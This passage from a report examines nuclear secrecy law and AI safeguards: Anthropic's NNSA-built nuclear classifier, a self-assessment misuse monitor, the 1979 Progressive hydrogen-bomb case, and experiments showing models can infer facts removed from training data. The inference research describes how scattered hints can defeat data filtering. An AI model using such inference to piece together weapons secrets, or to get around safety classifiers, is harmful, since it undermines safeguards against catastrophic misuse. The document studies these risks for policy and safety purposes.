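The order couldn't switch off the classifier, which runs on Anthropic's traffic whether or not any agency uses Claude. But a break with NNSA would do gradual damage. Anthropic runs no nuclear risk evaluations itself, so it would lose its only testers. Nobody with access to the secrets would tell the company when an indicator was outdated or when a more capable model had started giving a new kind of worrying answer.

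NNSA's wider role doesn't depend on Anthropic. *AI*, a Department of Energy web page on AI and national security, describes NNSA as leading the government's tests of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk. NNSA (2026) announced in June that it had worked with Amazon Web Services to set up the first cloud authorized across its enterprise to process Secret Restricted Data. The announcement lists the cloud's purposes as design, simulation and data analysis, and doesn't mention Anthropic or the classifier. But cleared staff could in principle use a system like this to run a developer's filter on real Restricted Data and report only the score. That would test the filter against the legal category itself, which the synthetic prompts did not do.

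### Nuclear risk in Anthropic's recent safety documents

Anthropic's published safety documents now focus on other weapons. According to Anthropic's summary, an earlier version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets rules for when a model needs stronger protection, had a single threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The version that took effect in 2026 has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the company's commitment to keep strong protections, including classifiers, in place when a model reaches those thresholds.

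Anthropic's reports under the new policy follow the same pattern. The February *Risk Report* (2026) covers four categories of catastrophic risk, two on chemical and biological weapons and two on AI systems that sabotage their developers' work or automate research. The August edition covers three categories, and the blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists chemical and biological production as the only one about weapons.

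Anthropic's February system card for Claude Opus 4.6 had a short section on nuclear risk that described the partnership with NNSA. The September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has no nuclear heading in its table of contents, and its weapons evaluations cover chemical and biological weapons. It describes real-time classifiers for those weapons and a program that lets vetted life scientists use the model with fewer restrictions. A nuclear engineer whose legitimate questions set off a filter might want a similar program.

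Anthropic does not appear to have dropped its nuclear safeguards. In its February risk report, the company noted that catastrophic risks were not the only ones it considered important, and that its usage policy and safeguards teams handled others. In *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm*, Constantin (2026) reported in July that the company was still hiring analysts to prevent its AI from helping anyone build a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. But it has become harder for outsiders to find out whether the nuclear classifier still runs, on how much traffic, and whether it can now block an answer.

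Anthropic has also added a more general monitor. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks Claude, after each response, to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude reports whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. At a 1 percent false positive rate, the system flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones.

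Self-assessment could catch nuclear misuse that the nuclear classifier misses, particularly on traffic the classifier doesn't cover. Zhang and colleagues found that it had already revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. But they tested it against another AI system's opinion about harm, whereas experts with access to the secrets checked the nuclear classifier's labels. For enforcing the Act, self-assessment is therefore further from the legal definition than the classifier is.

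### Other developers

Anthropic hoped that other companies would copy the classifier. It planned to share the approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier model developers, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. Running it may well be easy, but checking it takes more work, because each company has different users and models, and someone at NNSA would have to review the results again.

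The Frontier Model Forum now has a group working on nuclear risks. *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, the group's page, describes its aim as developing a shared understanding of threats, evaluations and safeguards, and commits the Forum to publishing material only after careful review by experts. The page links to news of Anthropic's classifier but names no company that has adopted it, though companies may be using it without saying so. The Forum's caution is reasonable, since a detailed account of a filter could help people get around it, but it leaves the public unable to tell whether companies already share a safeguard or only intend to.

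OpenAI announced its own partnership with the national laboratories in early 2025 and expected it to lead to joint safety projects on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI announces US National Laboratories partnership*. The Decoder reported that OpenAI planned to carefully review each nuclear-related use of its models at the laboratories, with guidance from its researchers who held security clearances.

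Those reviews concern what the laboratories do with the models, not what a chatbot tells the public. But they suggest another way for a developer to work with secrets it can't see as a company, which is to employ some people who can. A cleared employee could compare a filter's decisions with the classification guides and find mistakes that no list of warning signs would reveal. The employee would then have to get uncleared colleagues to fix the filter without telling them what it had missed.

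## The Progressive case and public facts that became secret together

In 1979 the government asked Robert Warren, a federal judge in Wisconsin, to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine in Madison, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, the freelance writer who wrote it, said that all his information came from unclassified sources. Warren had to decide whether a particular text assembled from public sources was secret. NNSA never had to tell Anthropic whether such a text was secret.

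### From the magazine to the courtroom

The magazine itself alerted the government to the article by delivering a copy to DOE on February 27, with a letter from Samuel Day, the managing editor (Warren, 1979, *United States v. Progressive, Inc*). Day wrote that the article contained technical information about hydrogen weapons and asked the department to verify its accuracy.

DOE's Director of Classification and an assistant secretary, Duane Sewell, read the copy and decided that a significant portion was Restricted Data at the Secret level. DOE's general counsel told the editors this by telephone on March 1, two days after the article arrived. On March 2 Sewell met the magazine's staff, told them DOE objected only to the secret portions, and offered to help rewrite those so that the rest could appear.

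The magazine refused, and its lawyer told DOE on March 7 that it would publish unless the government promptly got a court order. The government sued the next day, and on March 9 Warren issued a temporary restraining order barring the magazine from publishing any Restricted Data in the article. He postponed the next hearing by ten days so that both sides could file more evidence. On March 26 he granted a preliminary injunction, which would keep the ban in force until the court decided the case, and two days later he signed 21 findings of fact.

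An order like this is a prior restraint, which forbids publication before it happens. American courts are much more suspicious of prior restraints than of punishment after publication. Warren believed that no court in the country had ever restrained a publication in this way.

### What the two sides argued

The government's broadest claim was that it could classify and censor information from the public domain if that information became dangerous enough "when drawn together, synthesized and collated". A court that accepted this claim could ban an article even if every fact in it was already in print.

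The government also claimed, more narrowly, that the article contained a core of information nobody had ever published. If that was true, the government hardly needed the broad claim. Its lawyers connected the two claims by arguing that a court should compare the article's practical effect with that of earlier disclosures. They said the danger came from explaining certain concepts together, which no earlier disclosure had done.

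The defendants replied that the article contained only public data that any diligent seeker could find, and that other countries already had the information or could get it. This argument rested partly on the wording of the Atomic Energy Act. The section that the government relied on forbids people to disclose Restricted Data if they have "reason to believe" that somebody will use it to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage. Information that a nation already has is unlikely to give it an advantage. So even if the article was born classified, the government still had to show that the defendants had reason to believe somebody would use it in one of these ways.

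The defendants also had a political argument. Morland thought citizens needed the information to form opinions about nuclear weapons, and Erwin Knoll, the magazine's editor, said publication would show that secrecy didn't keep the country safe. Warren called their campaign laudable but could find "no plausible reason" why the public needed technical details to debate policy. The defendants could have answered that the details were their evidence, because a reporter who says a secret is easy to find is more convincing if he has found it.

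### What the experts swore

Both sides relied on affidavits, written statements made under oath. The government's came from the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy, the heads of the two weapons design laboratories, and Hans Bethe, a physicist at Cornell University. Bethe concluded that the public literature did not reveal the concepts in the article, and said he didn't believe scientists outside the government's weapons programs knew them.

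The defense also had physicists, several from the government's own laboratories, including Ray Kidder of Livermore and Theodore Postol of Argonne. In *The United States vs. The Progressive* (1979), a selection of excerpts the magazine printed, defense witnesses swore that someone with an ordinary knowledge of physics could deduce the basic principles from public material. One thought a physicist would need hours rather than years. A government witness thought getting from the public material to the article's account would take "extensive analysis and creativity".

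The defense witnesses mostly argued that a physicist could work out the whole account. Hardly any of them swore that a single public document already contained it. The government's witnesses mostly swore that nobody had written it down. Both claims could be true, in which case the dispute depended on whether information that people can deduce, but haven't published, is public.

Witnesses on both sides also had a reason to misjudge how easy the deduction was. A defense witness pointed out that people who work with classified information may struggle to judge what others could infer without it. A weapons designer who knows which published hints are correct can't easily imagine not knowing. This could make the deduction seem either easier or harder than it is, and it applied equally to the defense witnesses who worked at Livermore.

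Secrecy made the dispute harder to resolve. Five of the defense's physicists could not legally read the article they were giving evidence about. The Justice Department had denied clearances to three before the hearing, and the other two had refused on principle to accept them. The government also put much of Kidder's second affidavit in the court's secret file. One of the government's witnesses acknowledged having no scientific training and relied on what the others had said.

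Outside groups had filed briefs, and somebody suggested that Warren appoint a panel of experts to tell him how dangerous publication was. He decided that a panel would "merely proliferate the opinions of experts arrayed on both sides". That often happens when experts disagree about a forecast. His objection is less convincing on whether an idea had appeared in print, because a small group with clearances could have read the cited sources and reported what each contained.

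Warren did propose a different panel of five mediators: two senior weapons scientists, two people from the media, and a lawyer or retired judge as chair. They would have needed clearances and had ten days to help the parties agree on deletions. The Federation of American Scientists had urged an out-of-court settlement. Warren said he would issue the injunction if either side declined mediation, and he issued it that day.

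### Three objections to the article

In finding 15, which contains most of his reasoning about what was public, Warren found that the article contained vital concepts "that are not found in the public realm". He also found that it gave a more comprehensive, accurate and detailed account than any earlier publication, although some of its information had already appeared in scattered public sources. Elsewhere in his opinion, he said the court had to recognize the skill that went into the article. A filter would have to do something different to enforce each of these points.

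If an idea was missing from the public realm, the government didn't need to argue about synthesis, because the idea would be Restricted Data on its own. To enforce this, a filter would have to recognize particular ideas, however briefly the model expressed them. One affidavit located the basic "secret" in eleven lines of the manuscript. The developer would need either a list of secret ideas, which officials won't give to people without clearances, or a way to establish that an idea appears nowhere in the open literature. Finding an idea in print proves that it was published, but failing to find it is much weaker evidence that it wasn't. Even the witnesses in this case, who knew the literature about as well as anyone alive, disagreed.

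Warren came closest to the government's theory of synthesis when he objected that the article was fuller and more accurate than earlier ones, because that objection would apply even if every idea in the article was public. A filter applying this test would have to compare the model's whole answer with the best account already in print. It could perhaps estimate how complete and detailed the answer is, but not how accurate. Warren noted that public sources suggested several possible designs and that none correctly described the American type. Someone without access to secrets can't tell which of two equally detailed accounts is right.

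The baseline for the comparison also changes, because once somebody publishes a full account, a later one has to be fuller still to exceed everything before it. The filter's developer would have to decide whether to include illegally published accounts in the baseline.

Sewell offered to rewrite the secret portions, and a model could similarly give a more general answer instead of refusing when the problem is too much detail. Somebody would still have to decide how general the answer must be. At DOE, people who had read the classification guides made that decision.

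Warren's remarks about skill mainly answered the claim about diligent seekers. Morland had to recognize which information was relevant, ask the right questions and make correct guesses. Warren compared this to the work of the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. The result was not obvious to everyone who saw the photograph.

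A filter can't apply this test by reading the answer, because a paragraph looks the same whether the model worked it out or copied it from an old magazine. The developer would need to trace where each part came from and how much of the selecting the model did. It is also unclear which side the argument about skill would favor today. If anyone can have a program do the selecting, the result is no longer out of most people's reach, which helps the defense. But a judge who thought as Warren did might answer that the program is what puts the result within their reach, and the government made the same complaint about Morland.

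### The disparity of risk

Warren admitted that he might be wrong and compared the two possible mistakes. Wrongly blocking publication would seriously infringe the magazine's First Amendment rights, but a later court could correct that error, whereas wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He called this difference the "disparity of risk" and gave it as a main reason for the injunction.

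Warren used no numbers, but the argument resembles an expected-cost calculation. Let *p* be the probability that publication leads to catastrophe, *C* the cost of the catastrophe and *R* the cost of wrongly restraining the press. A judge who only compares costs would forbid publication whenever

*pC* > *R*.

If *C* is a million times *R*, any probability greater than one in a million is enough, and if *C* has no limit, any probability above zero is. A developer who set a filter's threshold this way would keep lowering it until the model refused almost everything about nuclear physics.

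The Supreme Court had set a much stricter standard in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), when it held that Minnesota could not ban a newspaper as "malicious, scandalous, and defamatory". It left a few narrow exceptions. In wartime, for example, the government might stop someone from publishing the sailing dates of transport ships or the number and location of troops.

The Court returned to the subject in 1971, after the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* obtained the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions about Vietnam. In *New York Times Co. v. United States*, the newspapers won six to three, but the six justices gave different reasons. Justice Hugo Black, joined by William Douglas, wrote that the injunctions should have been lifted without oral argument. Other justices in the majority thought national security could sometimes justify a restraint, so their conditions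 for allowing one matter most for later cases.

James Oakes, an appeals judge who had voted for the *Times* in a lower court, set out those conditions in *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint Since the Pentagon Papers* (1982). Justice William Brennan required proof that publication would "inevitably, directly and immediately" cause an event comparable to endangering a transport ship already at sea. Justices Potter Stewart and Byron White asked whether disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people".

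Both tests require near certainty, however large the harm, so in the calculation above they set a minimum for *p* that a bigger *C* can't lower. Warren wrote that the government had met the test of "two Justices", which he restated as "grave, direct, immediate and irreparable harm", leaving out the word "surely". In his conclusions of law, he restated the same test as a "likelihood" of such an injury.

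His findings have a similar gap. He wrote that the article "could" shorten the time some countries needed to get a thermonuclear weapon, and then that publication "will" cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage by speeding those countries up. The second finding matches Stewart's wording much better, but only because it counts the acceleration itself as the damage. The disparity argument combines the severity of annihilation, which was a remote result, with the probability of faster weapons programs, which were a fairly likely one.

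Oakes objected that speculative harm could not justify the injunction under the Pentagon Papers standard, and that judges using Warren's approach would always restrain publication when the possible disaster was large enough. He noted that the approach did fit Judge Learned Hand's older test, which weighs "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability". But Hand wrote it for a case about punishing people for what they had already said.

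Warren gave three reasons for treating the Progressive case differently from the Pentagon Papers case. The Pentagon Papers were historical, covering events between three and twenty years old. The government had shown little harm from publishing them beyond embarrassment. In the Progressive case, a specific statute covered the disclosure and authorized an injunction.

The first reason is sound, because a correct explanation of a weapon doesn't become harmless after twenty years. The second makes the 1971 case look easier than it was. In *New York Times Co. v. United States*, Stewart wrote that he was convinced the executive branch was right about some of the documents, but he still voted for the newspapers because he couldn't say that disclosure would surely cause damage. The statute is an important difference, since Congress had passed no comparable law for the Pentagon Papers. But a statute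 can't lower a constitutional standard, and Warren said he would have granted the injunction without it.

Warren's comparison with troop movements is weaker. An enemy that learns when a ship will sail can attack it within days, using weapons it already has. A country that reads an article about the hydrogen bomb still needs what Warren called "a large, sophisticated industrial capability" and a group of imaginative scientists. According to an affidavit in the magazine's selection, the existing thermonuclear powers had taken two to nine years to go from a fission explosion to a thermonuclear weapon. The article might have saved a country some of that time, but it could hardly have caused immediate damage in the sense meant in *Near*. Warren replied that modern war can begin without warning. That is true of countries that already have the weapons, but it doesn't shorten the time another country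 needs to build them.

The better argument for Warren is that a published weapon design stays useful and can't be taken back, whereas a ship's sailing date is worthless once the ship has arrived. The Pentagon Papers standard may also be impossible to meet for this kind of information, since nobody can prove in advance that a particular country will read an article and succeed in building a weapon because of it. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has a reason to want a different standard for weapons designs, but the Supreme Court's standard was in force in 1979, and Warren's own findings don't satisfy it.

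### The reports on the library shelf

The defendants soon found better evidence that the information was public. Two government laboratory reports had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos Scientific Library, where the defendants said the public had been able to read them for several years. Both sides agreed that one of the reports revealed the essential secret. The defendants also collected newspaper and magazine articles, some published since March, and asked Warren to lift the injunction.

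The government said that it had declassified the two reports by mistake and had taken them off the shelves as soon as it noticed. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, investigated and reported in *Erroneous Declassification of Nuclear Weapons Information* (1979) that the errors happened during a program that declassified nearly 1.5 million documents between 1971 and 1976. GAO found that DOE had taken many shortcuts and that no single group had carried a review through to the end.

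The two reports were not the only documents declassified by mistake. *DOE's Erroneous Declassification of Nuclear Weapons Design Documents* (1979) reported that about 6 percent of the documents in one rechecked group had been wrongly declassified. The rate for all 1.5 million documents may have been much lower, especially if DOE chose that group because its subject was sensitive. But anyone who trained a classifier on declassified documents as examples of harmless text would have labeled some secrets as harmless.

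On June 15, after a closed hearing, Warren refused to lift the injunction. In his second opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), he held that a mistaken release did not put the reports in the public domain. He could not tell whether foreign scientists or agents had read them, and he thought an earlier release should not bind the government if further release would endanger national security.

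He rejected the press articles for a different reason. He wrote that they were speculative and general, and that specifying the key concepts differed markedly from merely mentioning many that might or might not matter. He cited *Alfred A. Knopf, Inc. v. Colby* (1975) in support, in which an appeals court held that classified information is not in the public domain without "official disclosure".

The two rulings left the defendants with very little that could count as public. An accurate official report didn't count because officials had released it by mistake, nor did an accurate newspaper guess, because it wasn't official. A filter that followed Warren would therefore need information about why each source was public, as well as the source's contents.

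The Knopf case was also a doubtful model. It concerned Victor Marchetti, a former CIA officer who had signed secrecy agreements. As Oakes explained, the court held that Marchetti had effectively given up his First Amendment rights by signing them. Warren did not find that Morland had signed any such agreement.

Warren explained in his June opinion that he had granted the March injunction mainly to protect one key concept. He had found public information on some of the others but not on that one, and he considered keeping it secret vital. Because he thought the article contained something new, he never had to decide whether an article made entirely of public facts can become Restricted Data. He did describe the government's theory of synthesis, and he relied partly on similar reasoning.

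### How the case ended

The magazine appealed. On July 2, 1979, the U.S. Supreme Court refused in *Morland v. Sprecher* to order a faster hearing. It held that the defendants had in effect given up any right to one, because they had not asked the appeals court to speed up the case on the ground that they were under a prior restraint.

Meanwhile the information was spreading. Physicists at Argonne wrote to Senator John Glenn about published sources, according to Richard Parker's entry in Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment encyclopedia. DOE classified the letter, but seven newspapers printed it anyway. Then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, wrote his own letter disclosing the main principles, and a Madison newspaper published it on September 16.

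The government dropped its case the next day. The injunction could no longer keep the information secret, so the dispute was moot, meaning a ruling would have had no practical effect. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeals in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979) on October 1 without an opinion. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November, about eight months after Warren first stopped it.

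DOE officials wanted to find out who had helped the writers. Babcock and O'Toole's *Washington Post* article *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks* (1979) reported that officials suspected scientists at Argonne and Livermore and believed Hansen's letter drew on the government's own secret court filings. The Justice Department considered prosecutions under the Atomic Energy Act, but nobody was prosecuted over the articles. Some department lawyers thought any case would be flawed because the government had already admitted disclosing many of the same secrets by mistake. The government had used the Act for only one earlier criminal prosecution, a classic spy case.

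The suspicions also complicate the claim that Morland worked only from public facts. The government told the appeals court that he could write accurately only because someone with access to classified material had given him "significant guidance". The defense lawyers denied that the scientists assisting them had leaked anything. But Morland did interview government scientists, with DOE's permission. Even if none of them told him a secret, an expert's reaction to a question could have helped him choose between published ideas. A language model trained only on the published ideas lacks that help, so the case is weaker evidence than it first appears of what public text alone can reveal.

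### What precedent remains

Warren's opinion still provides precedent for later decisions about classification, as Parker's entry for Middle Tennessee State University says, but only in a limited sense. Lawyers can cite it, and another judge may find it persuasive, but a district court's decision doesn't bind other courts. Warren was also ruling on a preliminary injunction, so the government had to show that it would suffer irreparable harm without one, but needed only a reasonable likelihood of winning on the merits.

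Within those limits, he sided with the government on several points. He held that the relevant parts of the Act were not unconstitutionally vague or overbroad as applied to this case, and that "communicates, transmits or discloses" includes publishing in a magazine. He also applied the Act to a writer and editors who were not government employees. No appeals court has confirmed or rejected these conclusions, because the government dropped the case before one ruled.

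The standards from *Near* and the Pentagon Papers case have more authority because they come from the Supreme Court. Oakes thought it was unclear how that court would apply them to the hydrogen bomb, or to other technologies that people could abuse, such as recombinant DNA. To restrain another article made from public sources, the government would therefore have to meet a demanding constitutional test. It would have one favorable opinion from a trial judge and no ruling on whether facts that are public separately can be secret together.

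## What people and models have pieced together from public sources

Howard Morland interviewed government scientists before he wrote about the hydrogen bomb, so his case can't show how much a person could work out from public text alone. The Livermore weapons laboratory had investigated that question much more carefully in the 1960s.

### The laboratory's experiment

In the spring of 1964, Livermore asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a "credible" nuclear weapon from the open literature. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The project became the Nth Country Experiment, after the "Nth country problem," American analysts' name for their worry about who would get the bomb next.

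The National Security Archive (2025), a collection of declassified records at George Washington University, describes how the managers tried to keep secrets out of the work. The physicists had to avoid classified information. They could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, a safeguard Morland's interviews lacked, because a weapons designer's "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions" might have told them that they were on the right track.

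The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but it took three. Dobson and Selden then toured the CIA, the State Department and other agencies to brief officials on it. James Frank, a veteran Livermore weapons designer, introduced the briefings by explaining that everything about the experiment was Secret Restricted Data except that the physicists had used only unclassified sources and that they had succeeded.

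The laboratory had given the physicists security clearances because any weapon design information they produced would be born classified. The laboratory therefore applied the doctrine to work based on public literature before anyone knew whether the design was any good.

Outsiders still can't tell how good the design was. DOE partly declassified the summary report in 1995 but withheld its conclusions about whether the design was practicable, according to the Archive's earlier account, *1960s "Nth Country Experiment"* (2003). In *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012), Wellerstein pointed out that two reviewers quoted in the surviving fragments thought the physicists' confidence in one of their main predictions was unwarranted. He concluded that there was no public evidence of success apart from Dobson's recollection, decades later, that Frank had told the physicists their device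 would have worked.

The records published in 2025 make it somewhat more likely that the design was a success. They include Frank's statement to the officials he briefed and a State Department notice that describes the design as "workable". But the official who wrote the notice was summarizing a briefing, Frank didn't specify in his statement what he counted as success, and nobody built the device.

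The precautions may not have worked perfectly either. The physicists recorded "possible security leaks" they noticed at the laboratory and in the open literature. DOE has redacted the details, so it is unclear how much any leaks helped them.

### A student's paper and a programmer's letter

Private individuals have also tried to demonstrate that nuclear secrecy is futile. *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) recounts how nine young physicists wrote a manuscript for this purpose early in the nuclear age. The best-known attempt came in 1976, when John Aristotle Phillips, a third-year student at Princeton, wrote a paper on designing an atomic bomb from public information. He described himself as a below-average physics student and argued that if he could do it, almost any intelligent person could. He wanted the government to guard plutonium better.

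The physicist Freeman Dyson supervised the paper on the condition that he would provide no classified information. He gave it an A and took it out of circulation. The newspapers found out anyway, and in early 1977 someone from the Pakistani embassy asked for the design. Phillips "politely refused", Lange writes in *Rally 'Round the Cannon*, a column for Princeton's alumni magazine, and went to the FBI.

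Accounts of the official response conflict. Time magazine reported that Phillips used only public sources but that his paper became top secret once he had assembled them. *AI "Born Secret"?*, Zhang and Henderson's analysis of how the Atomic Energy Act might apply to AI, also says that the government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. Yet neither the FBI nor any other agency seized the paper.

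These accounts may be compatible, because on the broad reading of the Act the paper could be secret without anyone stamping or confiscating it. The DOE officials later recalled only laser technologies as classified private work, but they were discussing inventions and may have left Phillips out for that reason.

Chuck Hansen, whose letter ended the *Progressive* case in 1979, collected unclassified documents on weapons history. The government also sued a student newspaper publisher in Berkeley over his material. After another newspaper made both lawsuits pointless, DOE told the House Committee on Government Operations that the Act had been "an effective legal mechanism" and needed no major overhaul.

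At a hearing in March 1980, Representative Paul McCloskey objected that the law had not suppressed the information, and asked whether the government's main weapon was the threat of using the law rather than the law itself. Eric Fygi, DOE's deputy general counsel, replied that this "may very well be true". Such a threat could matter a good deal to a developer even if no court ever convicts anyone.

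Hansen's letter is weaker evidence about public sources than the Livermore experiment. He wrote it after months of publicity and court filings about Morland's article had made it clear that the article was worth taking seriously. Officials also suspected that he had drawn on secret filings.

### Knowing which facts matter

In each of these cases, getting the facts was easier than knowing how to choose between them. Dyson later wrote that Phillips's sketch was so rough that it was meaningless to ask whether the bomb would explode. He was more frightened by how quickly Phillips, who was 20, had collected the information.

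DOE's redactions suggest that it also considers the selection of sources valuable. It withheld the entire list of unclassified publications that the Livermore physicists had read. Each publication was public, but the list would have shown readers which ones a successful team had found useful.

In an espionage case from the Second World War, a man named Heine had compiled reports on the American aircraft industry for Germany. The court observed that his sources were open to anyone "willing to take the pains to find, sift and collate" the information. *The Progressive* relied on that case to argue that public information shouldn't be the basis for a prosecution.

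The government cited a less favorable case from 1978. An expert on the assassination of Martin Luther King Jr. believed he could identify many of the names the Justice Department had deleted from its investigative reports. The court held that this did not put the names in the public domain. If a judge applied the same reasoning to nuclear information, a fact could remain secret even though a knowledgeable person or a model could work it out.

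The work also took judgment that few physicists had. When asked at a briefing whether any three physicists could have done what the Livermore group did, Frank suggested they couldn't. The laboratory selected its staff strictly, and he put the three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the wartime scientists at Los Alamos did not.

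Frank thought a few pages of stolen blueprints would convey some basic facts but much less understanding. The Archive connects this to tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by working with experienced colleagues and can't easily write down. Wellerstein argues that American and Soviet designers could trust their calculations because they had checked them against thousands of test explosions, which an amateur can't do. Critics made the same objection to Phillips's design.

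Turning a paper design into a weapon also requires obtaining the nuclear material, which remains the biggest barrier, and building the device. This is a good reason to doubt headlines about students building bombs. But the Atomic Energy Act's definition of Restricted Data covers data "concerning" weapon design, whether or not the design works, so Livermore's lawyers could treat the physicists' notes as secret without a successful test.

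### Facts scattered through training data

A language model makes selection much easier, since it has already processed more text than any student could read. Researchers have used harmless facts to study the separate question of whether a model can infer something the text never states.

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) asked what happens when a developer removes a dangerous fact from the training data but leaves hints scattered through other documents. They chose a fact to hide and generated many documents that depended on it without stating it. They then fine-tuned an existing model, or trained it further, on these documents and tested it with different kinds of questions that it could answer well only if it had learned the hidden fact.

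In one task, the training documents gave distances between well-known cities and "City 50337", which was Paris. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometers away, and the researchers added errors to the distances so that the model couldn't match them with figures it had memorized. They did the same for São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, with about 5,000 training examples for each city. After training, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 named the hidden city correctly 56 percent of the time on average, without any examples in its prompt and without writing out its reasoning.

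The other four tasks were more abstract:

| What the model saw in training | What it had to infer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single flips of a coin | Whether the coin landed heads 70 or 80 percent of the time | The probabilities that models gave the 80 percent answer correctly sorted 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models |
| Single inputs and outputs of an unnamed function | The function, such as *x* + 14 | GPT-3.5 could define most of the simple functions but struggled with more complex ones |
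| Outputs from a mixture of two functions, with no names to tell them apart | Which two functions were in use | GPT-3.5 beat the baseline but did poorly overall |
| Whether sums of several hidden values were odd or even | Whether each value was 0 or 1 | GPT-3.5 gave the correct values an average probability of 80 percent |

In the coin task, each training document contained at most a tiny part of the answer, so a censor reading them one at a time would have found nothing to remove. The researchers calculated that a model needs at least 122 flips to distinguish, with 90 percent confidence, a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time from one that lands heads 80 percent of the time. In 122 flips, the first coin gives about 85 heads and the second about 98, and chance commonly moves either count by about five.

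GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave to both. This suggests the ability grows as models improve, although the two models may have differed in other ways. Both are now far behind the best models.

There are several reasons not to apply the 56 percent figure to nuclear secrets. The training documents covered one narrow subject, repeated thousands of times, and the label "City 50337" made it clear that there was something to identify. Real libraries are much messier. The model had also already learned about Paris and only had to connect City 50337 to it. A missing idea in weapons physics might not match anything the model has learned. Treutlein and colleagues thought 2024 models were unlikely to make such inferences in situations relevant to safety.

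*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes tests of whether models can combine two facts they learned separately. For example, a model that learned that Ann's husband is Bob and that Bob was born in Leeds would have to say where Ann's husband was born. Without writing out the intermediate step, models failed when both facts were invented and came from fine-tuning, but could succeed when one fact was real and came from their original training. Nuclear physics in the open literature is more like the second case, so the failure with invented facts is only mildly reassuring.

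Many follow-up studies look at facts about the model's own behavior rather than facts about the world. In one experiment summarized in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), researchers trained models to choose the riskier of two options, and some of the models could then describe themselves as risky. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) mentions a model that learned to give 19th-century names for birds and then behaved more generally as if it were living in the 19th century. The models in these experiments picked up patterns that nobody had stated, but they didn't have to discover an unpublished fact.

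The research most relevant to judgment is *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), which reports that models absorb more from reliable sources than from unreliable ones if their training also includes examples that agree with the reliable sources and contradict the others. Perhaps a model could learn which physics authors to trust in the same way. But for weapon designs, the examples that would show which authors are right are mostly test results, which are secret.

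These experiments mostly test what a model can infer without writing out its reasoning. A chatbot may also reason in writing or search the web, and either could make the inference easier.

### Can a model reveal secrets it never read?

Anthropic's nuclear classifier led to a public argument about whether there was anything for it to catch. In a *WIRED* article, *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*, Gault (2025) asked whether it would work. One critic, Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, called Anthropic's promise "security theater". The institute summarizes her view as being that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier is moot.

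Anthropic answers that it is preparing for future models, which may give users dangerous knowledge that current ones can't.

Khlaaf's argument is strong for facts that people can learn only from secret experiments. A model can guess an unpublished number from a test explosion but has no good way to check the guess. She also identifies a real risk that safeguards make the product look more impressive, since a company that guards against its model's nuclear abilities implies that the model has some.

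But her premise is hard to establish because some classified facts are in the open literature. Claude's training data may include them even if Anthropic never obtained a classified document.

The born-classified rule is a bigger problem for her argument because it can apply even when nothing was leaked. Zhang and Henderson think a developer would very likely be liable if its model produced nuclear information by combining public sources. They may overstate how settled the law is, but the government took a similar view in the *Progressive* case, and at Livermore it treated such a synthesis as secret from the beginning.

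Mathematics offers the clearest evidence that models can go beyond their training text. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a problem open since 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. By July, someone using Anthropic's Fable model had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. Nobody had these results before, so no training document could have contained them. The claim that a model is "only as good as its training data" is therefore true only if the data is taken to include whatever the model can derive from it.

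The results aren't direct evidence about nuclear knowledge. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that the Jacobian counterexample is extremely quick to verify, so a model or its user can discard wrong attempts until one works. A weapon design has no comparable check on paper, which is why the Livermore reviewers and Phillips's critics doubted the amateurs' confidence. Mathematical ability might help a model with the calculations, but it can't supply missing measurements.

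Anthropic's reply is reasonable as a precaution, particularly given how quickly models have improved since 2024. It is also hard to refute, because there will always be a future model to prepare for. But it concerns a later danger, and the law could already apply. Khlaaf and Anthropic mainly disagree about capability, which matters a great deal for safety but doesn't determine whether an answer is secret.

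### The missing test results

NNSA's tests of Claude could help resolve the factual dispute, but neither NNSA nor Anthropic has published the results. The public doesn't know how many of Claude's answers were accurate, whether any contained Restricted Data, or whether newer models gave more worrying answers than older ones.

The decision to build a classifier after a year of testing suggests that NNSA saw some reason for concern, but it is weak evidence of what the testers found. An agency responsible for nuclear weapons might well take precautions even if the model had revealed nothing.

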